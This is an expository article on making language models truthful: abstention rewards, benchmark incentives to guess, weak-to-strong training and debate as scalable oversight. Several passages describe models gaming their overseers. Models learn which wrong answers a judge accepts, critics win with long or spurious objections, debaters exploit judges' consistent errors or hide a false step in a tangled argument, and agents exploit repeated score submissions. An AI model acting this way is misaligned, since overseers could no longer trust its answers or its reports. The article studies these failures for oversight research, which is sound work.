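| Points for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% confidence | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
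| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The more points the model got for saying "I don't know", the more often it said so and the fewer wrong answers it gave. Wei and colleagues prefer 0 points for "I don't know", because that produced the largest gap between right and wrong answers. But that measure also gives "I don't know" 0 points. If "I don't know" counted as half a point, the model trained with half a point would score higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best score for "I don't know" depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

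Like ether0's training, this method reinforces the attempts at a question that score above their average. Suppose one attempt is wrong and another is "I don't know". If both earn −1, training changes nothing. If "I don't know" earns 0, it beats the average and training makes it more probable. When another attempt is right, "I don't know" earns less than that attempt and tends to become rarer. With a score of 0 for "I don't know", the model therefore learns to decline questions it always gets wrong and to keep answering those it sometimes gets right. On a set of hard questions that almost no version could answer, the model trained this way declined 84.5%, while the one trained with −1 got nearly all of them wrong.

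Most of this gain came from the model declining to answer questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Without search results, its wrong answers across four sets of questions fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. With search results, its right answers rose, so it may also have learned to read documents better.

Training another copy of the model to reproduce the reference answers had the opposite effect. Without search results, its wrong answers on CRAG rose from 44.5% to 71.1%. Wei and colleagues think that copying answers the model didn't know encouraged it to make things up.

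### Rewarding text that contradicts nothing

A biography contains many claims, and no single reference answer covers them all. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used questions that people had asked chatbots and collected up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a second model compared each answer with the most relevant passages. The answer earned 1 if the second model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

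The team trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters this way. In long answers, the share of claims that the evidence didn't support fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong or unsupported.

Training reduced wrong answers on short questions from 60.6% to 27.6%. In PopQA, one of the two sets of short questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions and was right on 40.2% of those it did answer, up from 22.3%. When the researchers told it to guess every time, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. Training therefore barely changed how many questions the model could answer correctly, but made it better at declining those it would have got wrong.

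Under this reward, "I don't know" always earns the full point, so even a model that is 99% sure of its answer would score higher on average by declining. A separate penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour keeps it answering. When the team made this penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. The reward also doesn't penalise false claims that the retrieved passages don't mention.

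The alternatives had worse side effects. One rewarded the share of claims that the evidence supports, which a model can raise by adding true but irrelevant facts or by writing only obvious generalities. Training on this reward lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward left it at 53.9. Another alternative had a model rate overall quality from 0 to 10. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1, and training on such ratings made long answers slightly less accurate.

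### Why ordinary tests encourage guessing

Most tests of language models are like the −1 row in the table above, because they give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this is why models still hallucinate, that is, confidently state plausible falsehoods.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model that is 30% sure expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from declining, so it should guess, although it will be wrong seven times in ten. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model should decline. With a penalty of $L$ points, a guess is worth

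$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$. A penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile above 75% confidence, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. For a model that is 30% sure, any penalty above 0.43 makes declining the better choice.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing tests and stating it in the instructions, as some school exams do.

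They also explain why models have so many wrong answers to give. A model that learns by imitation will invent some facts even if its training text contains no errors, so these mistakes differ from imitative falsehoods. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, and a model that never saw a particular birthday can only guess. The proof compares writing an answer with an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones in an even mixture of the two. If $s$ is the model's error rate at sorting, its error rate when writing is at least

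$$2s - \frac{V}{E} - \delta .$$

$V$ is the number of acceptable answers, $E$ is the number of wrong ones, and $\delta$ measures a type of miscalibration that is usually small after imitation training. Suppose a model gives all 365 dates the same probability. Its probabilities don't distinguish the true date from the others, so $s$ is 0.5. There are two acceptable answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. With $\delta$ at 0, the model must be wrong at least 99.5% of the time, and picking a date at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

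Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many facts a model has never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This limit applies to models that have only been trained by imitation. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could therefore remove these errors, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to evaluate models.

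### Error rates in 2026, and objections to the argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, followed this up with experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. In February 2026 they gave the questions to four leading models with default settings. They also tested a check in which the model answers twice and replies "I don't know" if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The wrong-answer rates below are each model's accuracy minus its score under a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

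| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

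No people were tested on the same questions. Most would know few of the answers from memory but could find many with a search engine. Replying "I don't know" to every question scores zero. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2 to 7 points per hundred questions. With a three-point penalty, all four models scored below zero even though the instructions stated the penalty, so a person who admitted knowing none of the answers would have beaten them. The questions are obscure, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use, and newer models may do better.

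With a one-point penalty, mentioning it in the instructions raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 per hundred questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. These models could judge some of their own uncertainty but didn't act on it unless they were told about the penalty.

The same paper also compares two smaller OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of the questions, wrong on 20.8%, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, so it had higher accuracy but made almost four times as many errors. When told to give its best guess, GPT-5-mini attempted nearly every question. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, which suggests it would have been wrong on about nine in ten of the questions it had declined.

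OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the model's accuracy was lower because it often declined to answer, which is also a reason to doubt that tests fully explain why models guess. Developers choose their own training rewards and can penalise errors however leaderboards score them. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary scoring favours guessing, but they don't measure how much guessing it has caused. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that blames tests.

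An older model, GPT-4o, also declined to answer some questions without instructions about penalties. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it became more likely to decline as its confidence fell, and it declined half the time when its confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to its answers, was about 77%. A test-taker would use that threshold if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost about 3.3.

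Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The right threshold also varies, since making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1837", which may be the most useful kind.

### What happens when the record is wrong

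Nobody remembers more than a small part of an encyclopedia, so a model that reliably matched a good encyclopedia would be more reliable than any single person on the subjects it covers. But a model scored against the record loses points for correct answers wherever the record is wrong.

Suppose 3 out of 100 reference answers are wrong, and a model gains 1 point for each answer marked right and loses 1 for each marked wrong. A model that always gives the true answer scores 97 − 3 = 94, while one that copies the reference answers scores 100. The more truthful model gets the lower score, just as AlphaGo Zero scored lower than a weaker program when judged by how well it predicted professional moves.

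The effect on training depends on the kind of mistake. A model can memorise a mistyped birth year, but the error follows no pattern that would lead it to get other birth years wrong. If many sources repeat the same superstition, the model can learn to repeat it and perhaps to trust similar sources. When two web pages disagree, any definite answer contradicts one of them, so a model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward may score higher by leaving the subject out.

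Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The share that is false could be lower, because one wrong fact can contradict several right ones, or higher, because a wrong fact may contradict nothing. Some of these contradictions also appear in question sets that researchers built from Wikipedia.

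### Finding mistakes in the record

Semnani and colleagues found the contradictions with CLAIRE, a tool that uses a language model to look for conflicting passages, and people then annotated the results. In a trial, experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time when they used CLAIRE. A language model can therefore help people find errors in a record that models also learn from. But a contradiction shows only that something is wrong, and an editor still has to find out which passage is right.

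Scientific papers are a harder test, because the model has to follow an argument. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a trial on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs that had led to a correction or retraction. According to the paper, a single query to a language model would have caught more than half of the errors, and Google's tool would have caught nearly all. One of the researchers checked the automatic grading by hand.

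Those figures probably overstate how well the tool works. Every paper in the trial had a known error, so the trial couldn't measure how often the tool would wrongly flag a sound paper. The models may also have seen some of the corrections during training.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) avoided the second problem by creating new errors. They made 713 test cases by having language models alter peer-reviewed papers so that a key claim no longer held. GPT-5, the best model they tested, identified the planted error in only 39.1% of cases, even with ten guesses at each. Planted errors may be harder to spot than real ones, and the tool in Google's trial is newer, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

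*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a search for unreported errors in papers published at leading AI conferences and in a journal. One model looks for objective mistakes, such as miscalculations, and a second rechecks each one and discards false alarms. Because two models can share a misunderstanding, their agreement is weaker evidence of an error than a correction by a paper's own authors.

In both the Wikipedia study and Google's trial, people made the final confirmation. Checking a suspected error in a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so people can confirm mistakes they would have missed on their own. Once they correct the record, developers can train the next model against the corrected version. But if every source repeats the same mistake and nothing else in writing contradicts it, a model that only reads cannot find it, and somebody would have to make a new measurement.

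## Does skill gained on checkable questions carry over to questions nobody can check?

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, so developers can score millions of attempts without relying on an encyclopedia. In the usual method, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, then gets a score of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Language models have made large gains in mathematics and programming this way.

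Practice on checkable problems might also make a model more truthful about history or medicine. Solving hard problems requires a model to notice wrong steps and try others, and it could learn to check factual claims in the same way. But the model also learns to give a definite answer, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. That does little harm in mathematics, where the question usually contains everything needed to work out the answer. But a model cannot work out a person's birthday by reasoning if it has never seen the date, so it may guess.

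### The o3 result

OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini all learned to reason through reinforcement learning. When OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, it published their results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column is the remainder, presumably questions the model declined.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

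The newer o3 made twice as many errors as o1, but it also answered more questions. For every 100 questions, it answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point, o3 scores higher than o1 only when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.7 points.

OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims, both accurate and inaccurate, and said the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's errors partly to its size, since smaller models know less. The gap between o1 and o3 was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 was wrong on 51% of questions and o1 on 44%. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of training on mathematics and code, because o1 was also trained with reinforcement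 learning and the models may differ in many other ways.

In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA tests, the later GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini, mainly because it declined to answer far more often, while the full GPT-5 did about as well as o1. A reasoning model can therefore learn to decline, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading systems match experts on many exams and "still provide false information at times".

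### Training on mathematics alone

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems and told them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. One of them, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, declined to answer 30% of a set of mathematics problems that have no solution before training, and 8% after.

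In one problem, somebody had written consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erased one, leaving an average of 35 and 7/17. The researchers had made the problem unsolvable by deleting the condition that the numbers started at 1. A model trained on ordinary problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered that the erased number was 37.

The trained models also gave answers to most factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. They declined between 1% and 16% of these, although they had rarely declined them before training either.

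Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The four models now declined to answer 94%, 99%, 70% and 35% of the unanswerable factual questions, although this training had used only mathematics problems. Their accuracy on solvable mathematics problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but it fell by up to 10 points on one set of 40 questions.

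This looks like a general habit of doubting that carried over from mathematics to facts, but the experiment can't confirm it. All the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so a model could have scored 100% on the factual questions by declining them all. The models may have learned to recognise when a question lacks an answer, or just to say "I don't know" more readily outside mathematics. Some training examples were also faulty. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the supposedly unsolvable problems and found only 87% suitable.

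### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can also state how confident it is in each answer, and training can reward it for getting this right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward that Chandak and colleagues started from in their forecasting work, which can be written as

$$R = c - (q - c)^2 ,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

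$$p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

The model scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real probability. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training scored only the confidence, with $-(q-c)^2$, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and earn 0, the highest possible score. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would also reward deliberate errors, even with the extra point for a right answer. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberate error would still score higher.

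Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics and on five other sets of questions covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, advanced science and text passages. The confidence gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training reward | Accuracy, mathematics | Confidence gap, mathematics | Accuracy, other questions | Confidence gap, other questions | Brier score, other questions |
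|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.1% | 39 points | 47.8% | 45 points | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong only | 72.9% | 26 points | 52.5% | 49 points | 0.49 |
| Right or wrong, plus confidence | 72.7% | 10 points | 50.9% | 25 points | 0.28 |

Ordinary training raised accuracy by about 17 points in mathematics and 5 points elsewhere, so some skill carried over, but the ability to express appropriate uncertainty did not. The model's Brier score was 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.475 it would have scored by claiming certainty every time at 52.5% accuracy.

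The confidence reward roughly halved the gap on the other questions, but the Brier score of 0.28 is still worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving 50% confidence. The model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 52% after ordinary training. Much of the improvement therefore came from lower confidence in general, rather than from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

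The results were better when the researchers trained the model on 20,000 questions about text passages, with some or all of the relevant paragraphs removed for two-thirds of the questions. On six other question sets, including mathematics, the confidence gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training on the same 20,000 questions. The Brier score was 0.21, and the model ranked right answers above wrong ones about 68% of the time. Practice at noticing missing evidence may carry over better than practice at solving problems, but a test of one small model isn't enough to be sure.

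Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of telling the model to analyse its own uncertainty. Adding that instruction reduced the ordinarily trained model's gap on the six other sets from 46 points to 39. The model trained with the confidence reward had a gap of 26 points even when they told it to skip the analysis. It still sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

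A shrinking gap between a model's confidence and its success rate can be misleading when the model nearly always fails. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent whose gap fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12 after training with confidence rewards. The agent succeeded at only 5.7% of the steps scored, and its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have a gap near zero and a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better), while the trained versions scored 0.044 to 0.054. The trained versions also became somewhat better at telling likely successes from likely failures, but this gain was much smaller.

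The method also learns only from confidence values that appear in the model's own attempts, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model always outputs 90% or 100%, training can favour 90%, but it has no example of 30% to reinforce.

### Learning from easy questions

Researchers can simulate the step from checkable to uncheckable questions by training a model on easy questions and testing it on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues did this with open models of up to 70 billion parameters in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade and number of reasoning steps.

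One study compared three versions of a model on hard questions: one given no examples, one given easy examples and one given hard examples. The easy examples usually achieved between 70% and 100% of the gain from hard ones. For instance, if the three versions scored 50%, 58% and 60%, the share would be 80%. Easy examples could work better than hard ones when the hard ones were more expensive to collect or had less reliable answers. The benefit may start to shrink when the difference in difficulty is large.

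In some of these tests, the "training" was only eight or ten worked examples placed before the question, far too few to teach college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the easy examples draw out knowledge and skills the model already has, whatever the difficulty. This is encouraging for getting a model to use what it knows, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything new about hard questions.

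### Learning from an unreliable teacher

OpenAI's version of the problem used wrong answers as well as easy questions. In the future, people may have to train systems that know more than they do, so their corrections will contain mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The measure was the share of the gap recovered:

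$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers} - \text{teacher}} .$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the share is 0.5. A student that only repeated its teacher's answers would score 0.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers and more than 40% when the teacher was only a little weaker. When predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%. This last result matters most for truthfulness because the task is the closest to ordinary training on human ratings.

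The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, the student must repeat the teacher's mistakes on at least 15% of questions. When the gap in ability between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the teacher's quality limits the student and that too much training on the teacher's labels does harm.

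On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But the researchers could identify that point only by checking against the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues had more success by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works when the student's predictions are better than the teacher's. If the student has learned the same superstition from its training text, the method could strengthen the error.

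### AI agents searching for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels. The weaker model, or teacher, was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot reply people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

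The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on those answers. They used the scores to find which methods, and even which random starting points, happened to do well. Nobody could supply such a score for questions without known answers, so the same search would probably achieve far less than 97% on them.

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. The best one worked for judging both mathematics and code, but the other failed on code. When they applied a different successful method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the model's score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own judgments well enough.

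On the mathematics and code tasks, the agents also found shortcuts that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often right, and the agents could work out which models tended to write correct code.

### Why the hard questions need known answers

These experiments use questions whose answers people already know, because researchers need the correct answers to calculate how much of the gap a student recovered. The questions are hard only for the small model, or for a model trained on easy examples. Burns and colleagues also checked against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later.

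The student may have seen those answers, in the same or another form, in its original training text, which would make them easier to draw out. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues tested this on images, using AlexNet, an older image classifier, to train a newer model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student became much more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that a weak teacher can draw out an ability nobody demonstrated to the student, but people could still check what was in the pictures.

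Human mistakes may also be easier to copy than a small model's mistakes. In OpenAI's experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their small teachers' errors, perhaps because they had never learned to imitate small models. Language models do learn to predict what people write, so a model trained on human judgments can already predict fairly well what its teachers would say.

An answer key written by experts can't show whether a model has copied their mistakes, because the key contains the same mistakes. A truthful model can outscore one that imitates experts only on questions that experts got wrong and that someone has since settled by other means.

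## Can debate or self-play replace an outside check?

If people can't mark a model's answers on their own, copies of the model might help them. Two proposals from 2018 aim to create a training signal this way, without an answer key. Both borrow from AlphaZero's self-play.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training a model by having two copies of it debate a question in front of a human judge. Each copy states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each copy gains by exposing the other's errors. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

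The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, Alice and Bob argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about the passport, but can follow the argument once Alice mentions it.

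Debaters only have to show the judge the line of argument they disagree about. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2^20 (about a million) and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, so her opponent, Bob, names it and Alice splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play and a reliable judge, debate could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. They call this an analogy and don't expect real models to achieve it.

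### Iterated amplification

In the other proposal, from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person breaks a question into smaller ones, puts them to copies of the model and combines the answers. At the start the model answers at random, and the person does all the useful work. As the model learns to give the combined answers directly, its copies become better assistants, so the person can use them to answer harder questions.

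Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program that always split the problems correctly took the person's place. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people could split up messy real questions.

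### Where the comparison with AlphaZero breaks

| AlphaZero | Debate | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| The network suggests a move | The model gives an answer | The model gives an answer |
| Search looks ahead for a better move | An opponent looks for flaws in the answer | A person splits the question among copies and combines their answers |
| The network learns to copy the search | The model learns from winning and losing | The model learns to copy the assisted person |
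| A copy plays the other side | A copy argues the other side | There is no opponent |
| The rules decide who won | A judge decides who won | Nobody scores the final answer |

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate judged by the rules of Go. A novice can't tell whether one of its moves is good, but can watch another copy of AlphaZero reply, follow the game to the end and count the score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that few problems take the form of such a game.

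Christiano compared AlphaGo Zero with amplification in a blog post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019). A commenter, Charlie Steiner, replied that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move badly, and that amplification has no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. In amplification, if the person combines answers wrongly, the model learns the mistake and passes it on in later rounds.

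A judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many debates, but a model can learn to exploit consistent ones. Suppose the truth sounds implausible on one question in ten. Judges side with the true answer in only 30% of debates on those questions, and in 70% of debates on the rest. A debater that always defends the truth wins 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A debater that defends the false answer whenever the truth sounds implausible wins 70%. Training therefore teaches the model to repeat the judges' error. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem because the winner of a Go game is always determined correctly by the rules.

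### Debates with human and model judges

Irving and colleagues ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. Neither debater could alter a pixel, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

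*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate in ordinary language. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, to a judge who hadn't read the story. A program marked which of their quotations came from the text. In a comparison called consultancy, the judge could question a single model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

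| Judges | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made the model judges more accurate, while making a lone consultant more persuasive made them less accurate. This is good evidence that the debater arguing for the true answer has an advantage, at least when debaters can't invent quotations.

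The advantage was smaller on other kinds of question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, the gain over a judge alone was small or absent.

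*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, people chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. Guessing would score 50%, so the debates mostly undid the effect of the false beliefs. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

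Carro and colleagues also say the gain carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

How a case is presented also affects people's verdicts. In a study of 369 people (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*), changes in presentation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether the changes favoured the right side or the wrong one.

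### Training models to win

None of these debaters had been trained by reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts, which would make debate resemble AlphaZero. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, a New York University group reported in September 2024 that training debaters to win further improved non-expert judges' ability to recognise the truth.

Google DeepMind published a larger test in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a smaller model voted eight times on whether the solution was right. If six votes favoured the solution, for example, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers kept the smaller model fixed throughout training. They knew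 the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

When the judge saw no criticism during training, its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning which wrong solutions the judge would accept. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, so the exact point at which training stopped mattered less.

| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
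|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and a real answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points), but only with a restriction that AlphaZero never needed. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which also left less room for sound objections. They think learning to fool the judge is probably the default result of debate training. They also describe a similar 2026 study by Wells and co-authors, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

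*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic is useful by pairing stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. The models were not trained during the study. A critic helped in three of five pairings. In those, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections rather than only summarising them. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, often because the critic had supplied something concrete, such as an input on which a program fails. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the earlier results.

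The gap in ability between debaters and judge also matters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and co-authors that compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method did worse as the stronger system improved.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can break up its argument in a way that hides the error. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither side can find that step in a practical amount of time. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false, but he has to name the faulty step. If he picks at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Otherwise the judge will see a sound step and side with Alice. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

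The original theory avoided such problems by assuming that the honest side could do unlimited work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals directly with tangled arguments. Bob gives each step a probability of being right instead of having to say which steps are wrong, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are off.

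In the example, Bob can give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so Alice hasn't established her conclusion. She can't object to his figure for the faulty step, because she can't find that step either.

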